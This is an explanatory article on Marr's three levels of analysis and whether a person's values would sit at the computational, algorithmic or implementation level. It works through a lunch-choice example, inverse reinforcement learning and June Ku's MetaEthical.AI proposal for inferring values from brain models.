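# Marr's levels of analysis and the question of where human values are located

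## Marr's three levels and what it means to locate a value

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining systems that process information, such as brains and computers. The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) held that fully understanding such a system means knowing three things: what problem it solves and why that is the right problem, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. He developed the scheme for vision, but it applies just as well to a brain choosing what to do.

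Some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would infer a person's values from a description of their brain, which requires knowing what to look for. The same brain can be described as a problem solver, a set of procedures or a mass of cells, and the person's values might be plain in one of these descriptions but missing from the others.

### From the fly to the three levels

Marr's three levels grew out of research on houseflies. In the early 1970s Tomaso Poggio joined the physicist Werner Reichardt at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, where Reichardt was studying how flies steer by sight. Reichardt and Poggio explained in *Visual control of orientation behaviour in the fly* (1976) that they chose the fly as a compromise, because its information processing was fairly complex but still open to quantitative analysis. Its brain has about a million neurons,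 which is halfway between a single-celled organism and a human on a logarithmic scale, according to Poggio and Geiger in *Werner Reichardt* (2011).

Reichardt held a flying fly in place, measured the force with which it tried to turn, and used the measurement to move the scene around it, so that the fly's steering controlled what it saw. Reichardt's group then worked at three levels. They wrote equations for how the fly fixes on a small dark object, tracks it and chases it. These equations came close to reproducing the real path of a male fly chasing another in free flight. The group also looked for the algorithms by which the fly detects motion, and for the underlying neurons and circuits.

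Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, drew a lesson from this work that also matters for values. The direction of the target and the speed at which it moves across the visual field guide the fly's horizontal steering. That is enough to intercept another fly a few inches away, but not an elephant a hundred yards away, because the built-in settings suit a nearby fly. The fly also sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit picture of the world around it, rather than just a few triggers and angles. An observer would naturally describe the fly as pursuing other flies, yet on this account nothing in its nervous system need stand for "another fly".

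Marr had started with single neurons. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. The theory disappointed him because, even if it was true, no one could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm. He had the same complaint about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Finding one would prove that it exists, but would not explain why the brain has it or how other cells could produce its response.

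Marr and Poggio combined the two lines of work at MIT in the spring of 1976. The fly paper had distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. As Poggio (2012) recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. A description of behaviour records what an animal does, while a description at the computational level also states the problem the animal is solving and gives a reason to think the solution is correct.

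The first written version of Marr's scheme had four levels. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed them as the nature of the computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms that run an algorithm, and the hardware that makes up the mechanisms, and called them "nearly independent". On their account, the problem fixes the computation, the mechanisms depend on the available hardware, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated this a few months later with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with the Fast Fourier Transform algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will get the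 same result with an optical method.

The choice of four levels matters little. Marr (1977), in *Representing Visual Information*, used two, one for what a system computes and why, and the other for how. In *Vision* he used three, combining mechanisms and hardware into one level, and presented them as the most useful three among several. Poggio (1981), in *Marr's Approach to Vision*, wrote that they "are not hard and fast divisions".

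It is a little unclear who deserves credit for the three levels. In the foreword to the 2010 edition of Marr's *Vision* (1982), Shimon Ullman, a student and later a colleague of Marr's, dates the explicit formulation to the 1976 memo. Poggio and Geiger trace the approach to Reichardt, with Poggio as the link. That claim comes from a speech in Reichardt's honour by a devoted former colleague, so it is probably somewhat generous, but the abstract of the fly paper does already mention different levels of "understanding" a brain or a computer. Poggio also pointed to earlier versions by Herbert Simon and Leon Harmon. By Poggio's own account, though, Marr contributed the top level in its final form, and much of the argument about values depends on that level.

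### The cash register

Marr explained the three levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, the **computational level**, describes what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a single number, 7. The order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it. These properties hold however the numbers are written.

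That covers the "what". The "why" is the reason for a register to add prices and not, say, multiply them. Marr found the reason in what shoppers think is a fair bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total either.
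- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr says that these conditions define addition, as a matter of mathematical theorem. This is slightly too strong. If the rules amount only to the four algebraic properties that Marr matches them with, other operations satisfy them too. A register that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices would meet all four, and would bill a shopper about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. The rule about the two piles excludes this register, but only if "the total" already means an ordinary sum. Marr's example still works, but it also shows how easily a list of reasonable-sounding requirements can leave open what a system ought to compute, including when the requirements concern a person's life.

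The reasons a cash register adds lie outside the register, in the practice of buying and selling. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) think the point of the computational level is to look beyond the mechanism to the task it serves, though other readers think the level is only a statement of what needs explaining.

The **algorithmic level** covers the representations a system uses and the steps by which it transforms them. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. The register might use decimal digits and the procedure that children learn at school. To add 37 and 48, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. A machine that worked in binary would write 37 as 100101 and reach the same total by different steps. Any representation makes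 some information easy to see and the rest harder to see. Decimal notation makes it easy to tell whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to tell whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse.

The lowest level, the **implementation level**, consists of the physical parts and events that carry out the algorithm. Toothed wheels, transistors and a child with a pencil can all carry a 1, and the child may be following the same algorithm as the cash register. Marr's most extreme example is a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

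Philosophers call this multiple realization, meaning that the same thing at a higher level can take many forms at a lower one. It happens twice in Marr's scheme, since many algorithms can compute the same function and many devices can run the same algorithm. So we can't infer a system's algorithm from the function it computes, or its physical makeup from its algorithm. Knowing the lower levels is not enough to explain the higher ones either. For example, a complete wiring diagram of the cash register would not explain why shops need to add up prices.

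Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware affects the choice of algorithm, for example. Nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions, while the wiring in conventional computers runs more or less in two, so brains can have far more connections per component. This favours parallel algorithms in brains and serial ones in computers. But each level also raises issues of its own. How independent the levels are is disputed. Poggio (2021), in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, doubts that the framework strictly applies to the brain, and Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, rejects it as a framework for neuroscience.

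Because the coupling is loose, a fact about the mind may need explaining at one level and not at another. The afterimage you see after looking at a light bulb is mainly a fact about the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Somewhere in the brain there must be a network with two stable states that flips along with it, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional interpretations. Preferences could resemble either case. A liking for curry might be mostly a fact about machinery, or it might be impossible to understand without knowing what the liking is for.

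### Values, utilities and rewards

A **value specification** is an exact statement of what a person values, in a form that an engineer could give a machine as its goal. "Make her happy" is not a value specification because it leaves open which states count as happy and how much of anything else the machine may give up to reach them.

People might try to get such a statement from a brain because they cannot write down everything they care about, with all the exceptions and trade-offs. Their choices are also an imperfect guide, because they sometimes choose in haste, in ignorance or by mistake. Whatever makes a person care about some things more than others presumably has its basis in the brain, so a good enough description of the brain might supply what the person could not write.

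Three mathematical objects come up again and again as candidates for the content of a value specification, and they are easy to confuse.

A **utility function** *u* gives each outcome a number, with *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*. If the agent only chooses between outcomes that are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 10, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. When there is risk, the sizes of the gaps also matter, because in the standard theory the agent compares expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability. For example, an agent might have to choose between the middle of three outcomes for certain and a fair coin toss between the best and the worst. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as the certain outcome. With 10, 2 and 1, it has an expected utility of 5.5, so the agent should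 take the toss.

A **reward function** gives each state or action an immediate score, which an agent uses to learn or plan. The score does not reflect what comes later.

**Expected future reward** does take account of it. It is the average, over the ways things might go, of all the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$E\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

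Here $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a hungry person can take a biscuit now, for a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, or stand in a queue, for a reward of −1 now and an 80% chance of a meal worth 3 at the next step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the expected future reward is −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.16 for the queue and 1 for the biscuit. The queue therefore has the higher expected future reward, even though the reward function assigns the biscuit a higher immediate reward.

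Researchers who study learning from reward often call this last quantity "value". The term causes no problems in their field, but it is confusing here because it refers to a forecast of reward, and the rewards may or may not be related to what a person cares about.

None of these definitions places what it defines at one of Marr's levels. For example, the same formula for a utility function may be an economist's summary of somebody's choices, with no claim about what goes on in the head, or a hypothesis that the brain stores a number for each option and compares the numbers.

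### The lunch chooser

For example, a woman eats lunch at a canteen that serves some or all of three dishes. She scores curry 3, salad 2 and cake 1, and always takes the highest-scoring dish on offer. Her brain might do this in at least two ways.

In procedure A, her brain stores the three scores. She looks up the score of each dish on the menu and picks the highest.

In procedure B, her brain stores three rules instead of scores: curry over salad, salad over cake, and curry over cake. She compares two dishes, keeps the winner, and compares it with the next dish if there is one.

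| Menu | Procedure A | Procedure B | Lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, salad | 3 is more than 2 | Curry over salad | Curry |
| Curry, cake | 3 is more than 1 | Curry over cake | Curry |
| Salad, cake | 2 is more than 1 | Salad over cake | Salad |
| All three | 3 is the highest | Curry wins both of its comparisons | Curry |

Both procedures give the same choices on every menu, and on the full menu it makes no difference which pair she compares first. The procedures differ in what they store. If the canteen adds soup, procedure A needs one new score and procedure B needs three new rules. For ten dishes, A needs 10 scores and B needs 45 rules. Procedure A also stores how far apart the dishes are, which procedure B does not. Her lunch choices don't depend on those distances, since she would choose the same food if the scores were 10, 2 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1. A neuroscientist who found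 the numbers 3, 2 and 1 in her head would therefore have found more information than her choices require.

The two procedures would also break down differently. Marr observed that algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways under strain. He and Poggio used this in their work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Evidence from perception experiments favoured their second algorithm over their first, while the computational theory stayed the same. In the lunch chooser, damage to the curry score in procedure A might move curry to the bottom of her ranking, but she would still have one. If damage to procedure B reversed only the rule about curry and cake, she would take curry over salad, salad over cake and cake over curry, a circle that no set of scores can produce. Without such damage, an observer could not tell from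 her lunches which procedure she uses.

Either procedure could also run on different hardware. Her neurons might store the scores as firing rates or connection strengths, or she could write them on a card.

If her values are the stored scores, she has values under procedure A but not under procedure B, which seems an odd conclusion about someone who never prefers cake to curry. If they are just the ranking that fits her choices, she has the same values under both procedures, and it is hard to see what looking inside her brain would add. Marr also asked why a cash register does what it does, and the same question applies to her ranking. Perhaps she ranks curry first because it keeps her full until evening or reminds her of home, but neither the scores nor the rules include such reasons.

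Five answers are in play:

- Her values belong to the problem that her choosing solves, at the computational level, so a description of them should state what her choices are for.
- Her values are part of the procedure by which she decides, at the algorithmic level, so it matters a great deal whether her brain holds scores or rules.
- Her values are physical signals, at the implementation level, such as activity in certain neurons that rises with the worth of a dish to her.
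- Her values are products of learning and evolution, which Poggio later added to the scheme as levels above the computational one, so a description of them should start from how she came to rank curry above cake.
- Her values are spread over many levels of organization, from synapses and neurons to circuits and the whole brain, and no single level contains them.

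## Values as the goal of the problem the brain solves

People often change how they do something without changing what they are trying to do. Suppose the canteen expands its menu to forty dishes. The lunch chooser would need 780 rules to keep comparing dishes in pairs, so she gives each dish a score instead, which takes 40 numbers. Her procedure is different, but nobody would say that she wants something different from lunch.

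This is the main reason to place her values at the computational level. A goal is what her behaviour is for, and it helps to explain what she does in new circumstances. If the canteen runs out of curry and she walks to a café that sells it, her liking for curry explains the walk, even though neither of her procedures has a step for leaving the building. The computational level also seems a sensible place to look for a value specification. A machine that orders her lunch doesn't need to compare dishes the way she does, and copying her procedure in detail would copy her mistakes too.

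Allen Newell, Daniel Dennett and John R. Anderson each developed a way to describe an agent by its goals while assuming little or nothing about its internal mechanisms.

### Goals without machinery

Engineers can describe a computer as devices, circuits, logic or a program, and a programmer rarely needs to know about the circuits. In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program. At the knowledge level, the system is an agent with knowledge, goals and a body that can act. The agent follows the principle of rationality: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

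Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour, regardless of how the agent stores that knowledge. Goals are internal to the agent, but he described them as fairly stable, and thought that observers could infer them from behaviour and that adults could sometimes state them. The knowledge level is not quite Marr's computational level. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Newell merged Marr's top two levels and then added his own above them. Whether or not the two levels are equated, goals are at a higher level than the procedures that serve them.

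The principle of rationality has to be extended when an agent has several goals, so Newell added that an agent with two goals will choose among the actions that serve both. Suppose the woman wants to stay full until evening and to spend less than £6. Curry or salad would keep her full, and salad or cake would cost less than £6, so she takes the salad, the only dish that does both. If she also wants something hot, no dish serves all three goals, because only the curry is hot.

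Preferences among goals would settle some of these conflicts, and expected-value calculations would help where outcomes are uncertain, but Newell denied that any set of additions would always determine what an agent does. His example was Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a woman he will marry behind the other. The princess knows what is behind each door and signals one to him. He opens it, but the story ends without revealing what was there. Newell thought we could not work out which door she chose even from a model containing everything she knew. He didn't count this against the model, because the dilemma "belongs to the princess, not to the scientist". He called the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at the level of the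 program.

Newell objected in a footnote that filling the gap with a utility function, which ranks every outcome, abandons the project of connecting actions to goals through knowledge of the world. Such a function gives the agent a complete set of preferences that already contains every choice. The objection matters for a value specification, which has to determine what a machine does when a person's goals conflict. If her goals don't settle those cases, an engineer who writes down a complete utility function for her has added something to her values.

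The philosopher Dennett reached a similar view by asking what it takes to have beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

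Dennett defends the intentional stance by imagining Martians who can predict everything a stockbroker does from physics alone, including how his fingers move as he dials the phone. If they don't also see him as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, they miss a real pattern, because countless other finger movements, his or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market. Something similar seems true of values. A perfect physical record of the lunch chooser would include every time she reached for the curry, but someone who saw only moving particles would not realize that reaching with the other hand would have served her just as well.

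One objection is that the intentional stance is too easy to apply. In Dennett's example, an observer could describe a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. He replied that this doesn't help us predict anything new about the lectern, whereas the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people will do. He accepted that two interpretations of the same person might work about equally well, but thought that radically different ones were a negligible problem in practice for anything as complex as a human being.

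It is less clear how much this requires of the brain. The abstract of Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything that is predictable in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". In *True Believers* he added that only a system with a rich internal organization could behave in ways that leave us with practically only one interpretation. He thought it was beyond doubt that people's behaviour has a pattern of beliefs and desires, but he thought the claim that the brain contains a roughly matching pattern of states was plausible but far from certain. If only the first claim is true, the woman's values could be real even though no part of her brain corresponds to any one of them.

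Using Dennett's strategy to write a value specification raises two difficulties. First, his observer attributes the desires that an agent *ought* to have, starting with a standard list that includes survival, food and comfort, and needs a special story before attributing a harmful or bizarre one. Some of what the observer finds will therefore be the observer's own view of what is good for people. Second, people need language to convey a desire as specific as one for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but Dennett noticed that language can also force them to be more exact than their desires were. In his joke, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. A value specification requires similarly exact answers about a whole life, and some of them might not exist until somebody asks.

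Anderson, a psychologist, turned the approach into a method for making testable predictions, called rational analysis. *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 1988) recounts that he had spent 15 years building models of the mind's machinery before Marr's arguments changed his view. His new working assumption was that the mind always optimizes how well the organism's behaviour is adapted. In rational analysis, a theorist states the goals of the cognitive system, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about the resources computation requires, derives the best behaviour, compares it with experiments, and starts again if the predictions are wrong.

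He compared memory to a library search, in which the system can only estimate which items the user needs. Let *p* be the probability that a person needs a particular memory, $C_R$ the cost of failing to retrieve it if they do, and $C_P$ the cost of retrieving it if they don't. The mind should consider memories in order of *p*, starting with the highest, and stop when

$$p\,C_R < (1-p)\,C_P$$

If missing a needed memory is nine times as bad as retrieving a useless one, the search should stop once *p*, the probability that the next memory is needed, falls below 0.1. Anderson estimated *p* partly from how often and how recently the person had used the memory, with a model of library borrowing. His estimates predicted how people speed up with practice and how they forget. He concluded that the real explanation was in the outside world, whatever mechanism the brain used.

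Rational analysis starts with a goal, though, rather than discovering one. Anderson had to supply the goal of memory and the two costs before he could derive anything. When a prediction fails, a theorist might fix it by changing the goal, the costs or the model of the environment. Anderson's discussion of why people sort things into categories shows how theorists make such choices. Much of the research seemed to be based on the assumption that people do it to use the same labels as everyone else. Anderson thought that the real purpose was to predict the properties of things, because people also learn categories that have no labels. That is a good argument, but it depends on a judgment about which goal best explains the behaviour.

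### From choices to scores

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. A simple version applies to lunch. It drops the assumption that the woman always takes the best dish, and assumes instead that her probability of taking a dish is proportional to exp(β × its worth):

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

Here *u*(*a*) is how much dish *a* is worth to her, the sum runs over all the dishes on the menu, and β measures how reliably she chooses the dishes worth more to her. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1 and the dishes have their old scores, the probabilities are as follows.

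| Dish | Worth | exp(worth) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| Salad | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| Cake | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

If β is 5, she takes curry more than 99% of the time.

An observer can work backwards from her choices to the scores. Suppose that in 100 lunches with all three dishes on offer, she has curry 67 times, salad 24 times and cake 9 times. If β is 1, the difference in score between two dishes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. That gives ln(67/24) ≈ 1.03 between curry and salad, and ln(24/9) ≈ 0.98 between salad and cake. If the observer sets cake at 1, salad comes out at 1.98 and curry at 3.01, very close to the original scores.

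The observer had to assume two of the numbers, cake's score and β. Setting cake at 1 is harmless, because adding the same amount to every score changes none of the probabilities. The choice of β matters more, because with a β of 2 the same lunches would imply gaps half as large. Even unlimited evidence about choices provably does not determine a person's values without further assumptions. The observer can estimate how much more she likes curry only because she sometimes has something else. If she had taken curry all 100 times, no finite scores would fit best, because a bigger gap would always fit slightly better.

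This suits the computational-level view because the formula contains nothing about neurons or steps. But it assumes a particular pattern of mistakes, and mistakes depend on the procedure. Suppose she goes back to procedure B, which has rules for pairs of dishes, and gets each rule wrong exactly as often as the formula predicts for a menu of those two dishes. If she compares curry with salad first and then compares the winner with cake, she will have curry about 64% of the time, salad 20% and cake 16%. An observer who applied the formula to these lunches would get scores of about 2.40, 1.21 and 1, and would conclude that she hardly cares whether she has salad or cake, even though she would choose salad 73% of the time if those were the only two dishes on the menu.

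A more ambitious argument for working at the computational level comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The argument starts with an imaginary society that has just invented computers and fears harmful programs. Its engineers try to prevent them with chips that run only approved algorithms. This seems naive, since people could still use the chips for harm. According to the argument, researchers make the same mistake if they try to guarantee good goals by restricting an AI system's algorithms, because algorithms do not determine goals. They need a formal theory of intention, with a basic unit, like the bit in information theory, and a way to measure the distance between two intentions. One candidate for the unit is the smallest difference that a feedback circuit, such as a thermostat, can detect.

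So far this view is more a hope than a theory. The claim that algorithms leave goals open is also only half right. Once we know what an algorithm's symbols stand for, the algorithm determines which function it computes, so the school method of addition can't turn out to be multiplication. But it doesn't determine the purpose of the addition. Marr's computational level covers both what is computed and why. The argument works only for the "why", and Marr's readers disagree about what that is.

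### What "why" could mean

Bechtel and Shagrir list several readings of the computational level. They had theories of perception and thought in mind, but each reading also implies something about the lunch chooser's values:

- Many philosophers think that the computational level only states what needs explaining. Her values would be a pattern in her choices, and the explanation would come from the lower levels.
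- Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat the top two levels together as an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. Her values would be a placeholder for something in her brain that neuroscientists have yet to describe.
- Others take the level to describe an ideal competence, which actual performance may not match. Her values would be what she would choose if she never slipped.
- Frances Egan thinks that it specifies a mathematical function. Her values would be a mapping from menus to dishes, and the fact that the dishes are food would play no part in the theory.

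Bechtel and Shagrir complain that most readers have dealt only with the "what". They take the "why" to refer to the environment, which explains why a system computes one function and not another. Their example is a brainstem network that helps control the eyes. It turns signals about how fast the eye is moving into signals about where the eye should be, which requires integrating velocity, or adding it up over time. An eye that turns at 200 degrees a second for a twentieth of a second ends up 10 degrees from where it started. The network integrates because position is related to velocity in this way, and a network that factorized numbers would not get the eye to the right place.

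The same computation could have a different use, or none, in a different world. Marr and Poggio's theory of stereo vision assumes that depth mostly varies smoothly across a scene. This assumption helps the brain match the two eyes' images because most surfaces are smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that in a world of spiky objects, the same function would not produce correct matches. So an observer would need to know about the world as well as the function to say what the function was for.

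This is harder to apply to values. An eye-movement signal can be wrong about the eye, but it isn't obvious what a preference for curry over salad could be wrong about. If she ranks dishes by how long they keep her full, her ranking tracks something in the world, and a nutritionist could correct it. If she likes curry because it reminds her of home, the ranking doesn't seem to need to match anything outside her except her own history. The environment can explain why something is a good means to her ends, but it is much less clear that it can explain the ends.

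Researchers can also be wrong about what the task is. Shagrir and Bechtel give the example of animal heat, which scientists tried to explain for about a hundred years. The scientists stopped around 1930, when they recognized that the heat was a waste product and not energy the animal could use for work. Someone studying a person's choices could likewise mistake a regular by-product for a goal.

"The goal" of a whole person could mean at least four things: the function her brain computes, a good fit with her environment, biological fitness, or what she would endorse on reflection. These can all differ, even for a single lunch. Suppose a woman is sixty, works at a desk, and decided last year that it is wrong to eat animal products, but has not yet changed her habits. She can choose a lamb curry, a salad with feta, or a cake, and only the cake is vegan.

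If her goal is the function her brain computes, it is to have curry, since that is what her procedure usually selects. If her goal is whatever fits her environment, it is probably to have the salad, because a heavy lunch makes her fall asleep at her desk. If her goal is biological fitness, her choice of dish is unlikely to matter, because she won't have more children. If her goal is what she would endorse on reflection, it is to have the cake.

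Writers mean different things by the computational level. Bechtel and Shagrir think that Marr wanted to describe the function a system actually computes, whereas researchers who model the mind as an ideal statistical reasoner describe the function it *should* compute and assume that the brain comes close. Anderson's principle is about fit to the environment. He declined to derive it from evolution, because evolution often fails to optimize, and treated it as a hypothesis to test. Dennett appealed to evolution more readily. His short answer to why the intentional stance works was that evolution designed people to want what they ought to want, although he admitted that this was not very informative. This answer also moves rather quickly from what helped our ancestors reproduce to what we ought to want. The two might often match for food and pain, but there is no reason to expect them to match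 on a question such as whether to eat lamb.

The word "adapted" does not specify a single goal either. *The Roots of Rationality* identifies six processes that make behaviour adaptive: thinking, learning and development in individuals, and market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution in populations. These processes work over different timescales and could easily favour different behaviour.

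Of the four, what she would endorse on reflection is probably closest to what most people mean by her values, but it is also the hardest to infer from her lunches. An observer could ask her, as Newell suggested, but her answer might depend on how long she had thought about it and what she had considered. Reflection is a procedure, so defining her goal this way requires describing part of her algorithm.

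## Values as part of the brain's decision procedure

Besides reflection, another reason to look at a person's procedure is that two people can make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose the lunch chooser has curry every day because she likes it best, and a colleague has it every day because he had it the day before. If the canteen announces that today's curry is burnt, she will take the salad and he will still take the curry.

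The main argument for placing values at the algorithmic level is that values move people to act, so it makes sense to look for them among the states that cause action.

Procedures A and B differ in a similar way. Suppose the canteen introduces a covered plate that is equally likely to be curry or cake. Under procedure A, she could average the scores for curry and cake and compare the result with the score for salad. Procedure B has no scores to average, and nothing else in it determines whether she would choose the covered plate over salad. An engineer who wants to know how she feels about the covered plate might find an answer inside her head if she uses procedure A but not if she uses procedure B, even though her past lunches are the same under both.

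A theory at this level has to explain what the states in a brain do, as well as which states there are. If she decides about covered plates without using her scores, for example by never eating what she can't see, the gaps between the scores don't affect anything she does, and it is hard to see why they should count as part of what she values.

### From brain states to a decision algorithm

The most detailed attempt is MetaEthical.AI, a goal for an AI system that June Ku wrote out as a computer program. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku (2019) called it "AIXI for Friendliness", after AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Ku also assumes unlimited computation, and gives the program a full causal model of the world in fine physical detail, including the brains of all adults. Ku hoped to solve the philosophical problems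 first and leave only engineering.

A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, shows how each variable depends on its causes, so it can be used to work out what would have happened if something had been different. A causal model of a brain gives its next state from its present state and input. The program then searches for a decision algorithm that the brain implements, which describes the person in terms of degrees of belief, preferences and rules for acting on them.

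A map *f* translates each brain state into a decision state, and it has to satisfy this condition:

$$f(T_{\text{brain}}(b, i)) = T_{\text{decision}}(f(b), i)$$

Here *b* is a brain state, *i* is an input, and each *T* is a transition rule that gives the next state. The condition is that letting the brain run for a step and then translating the result always gives the same decision state as translating first and then applying the rules of the decision algorithm.

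We can check this by hand with a very small brain. Suppose the woman's brain has two cells, P and Q, each either on (1) or off (0). At each step she smells fresh curry, burnt curry or nothing. Fresh curry turns P on, burnt curry turns P off, and P stays as it was if she smells nothing. Q flips at every step, whatever she smells. She reaches for the curry when P is on and for the salad when P is off.

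| Brain state (P, Q) | After fresh curry | After burnt curry | After no smell | Translation under *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | Wants curry |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Wants curry |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Wants salad |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Wants salad |

The map *f* ignores Q. The decision algorithm has three rules: fresh curry makes her want curry, burnt curry makes her want salad, and no smell leaves what she wants unchanged. Suppose her brain is in state 0, 1 and she smells fresh curry. Her brain moves to state 1, 0, which *f* translates as wanting curry. Applying *f* first gives the same result, because *f* translates 0, 1 as wanting salad, and the rule for fresh curry then makes her want curry. The results also match in the other eleven cases.

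Some maps from brain states to decision states fail. Suppose a map counts the brain as wanting curry when its two cells match and salad when they differ. Then 1, 1 and 0, 0 both count as wanting curry. But after fresh curry, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, which counts as wanting salad, while 0, 0 becomes 1, 1, which counts as wanting curry. No rule can give both results from the same decision state and input.

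Some silly maps pass. One swaps the labels, so she wants salad whenever P is on. Another bases her wants on Q instead of P, so they alternate at every step regardless of what she smells. A third assigns every brain state to the same decision state.

This is why Ku needs a way to rank the candidates. The outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) lists four criteria besides the mapping condition:

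- **Compression**: the decision algorithm should be a much shorter description of how the brain changes. In the example, two decision states and three inputs make six entries, in place of the brain's twelve.
- **Coherence**: the person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The two-cell brain is too simple to break them.
- **Instrumental rationality**: the person should choose actions that serve their preferences. This counts against the swapped labels, which would have her always reaching for the dish she doesn't want, and against the map based on Q, which would make her wants irrelevant to her reaching.
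- **Ambition**: the decision algorithm should explain as much as possible. This counts against the map with only one decision state, which compresses the brain extremely well but explains nothing.

The four criteria do sensible work in this example, although whether compression picks the right description of a real brain is a separate question.

The map identifies states that behave like beliefs and desires, but it doesn't yet establish what they are about. Ku starts with sensory states that refer only to their own occurrence, and builds other contents by combining them logically and causally. A person's thoughts are about curry, and not just a smell, when "the cause of this smell" explains the brain's workings better than "this smell" does.

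A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) doubted that anyone could identify a person's values from inside the head alone. A thermostat's spring opens or closes a switch, but an observer can't tell what temperature the thermostat is "trying" to reach without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that meaning involves more than reference. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals but mean different things, and the part of meaning that explains behaviour can lie inside the brain. This is a reasonable answer for people, who can think about causes, but it doesn't explain how to identify the thermostat's goal, and it isn't clear how much of human wanting resembles the thermostat's.

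### Which level this is

Ku's proposal draws on all three of Marr's levels. Its input is a physical description, which belongs to the implementation level. Its output is a set of states with rules for moving between them, which is an algorithm. Two of the criteria for choosing that algorithm, coherence and instrumental rationality, belong to the computational level because they concern what a person ought to believe and do. Ku describes the proposal as combining Dennett's intentional stance with the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation.

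Dennett required only that we be able to predict a person's behaviour, but Ku also requires inner states that change in the way a desire should. If the woman and her colleague have inner states that would respond differently to news about the curry, a good map should distinguish them even if that news never comes.

On the other hand, the proposal may be less algorithmic than it looks. Ku's initial version used ordinal utility functions, which record only the order of a person's preferences. A coarse enough map could translate procedures A and B into the same ranking, with curry over salad over cake, and the compression criterion would favor such a map. A commenter asked how the program's combined ordering could be used to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, which is the problem of the covered plate. Ku agreed that the utility functions would have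 to rank gambles as well as outcomes. Procedure A might supply such a ranking, but procedure B might provide no basis for one.

The rationality criteria cause trouble when the brain is not very rational, as in the damaged version of procedure B, whose three rules run in a circle. A description that gives the woman a utility function has to treat at least one of the rules as a mistake. Reversing any one of the three produces a consistent ranking, each with a different dish on top. Perhaps traces of the damage would show which rule had changed. If they didn't, the choice of ranking would come from the criteria rather than from her.

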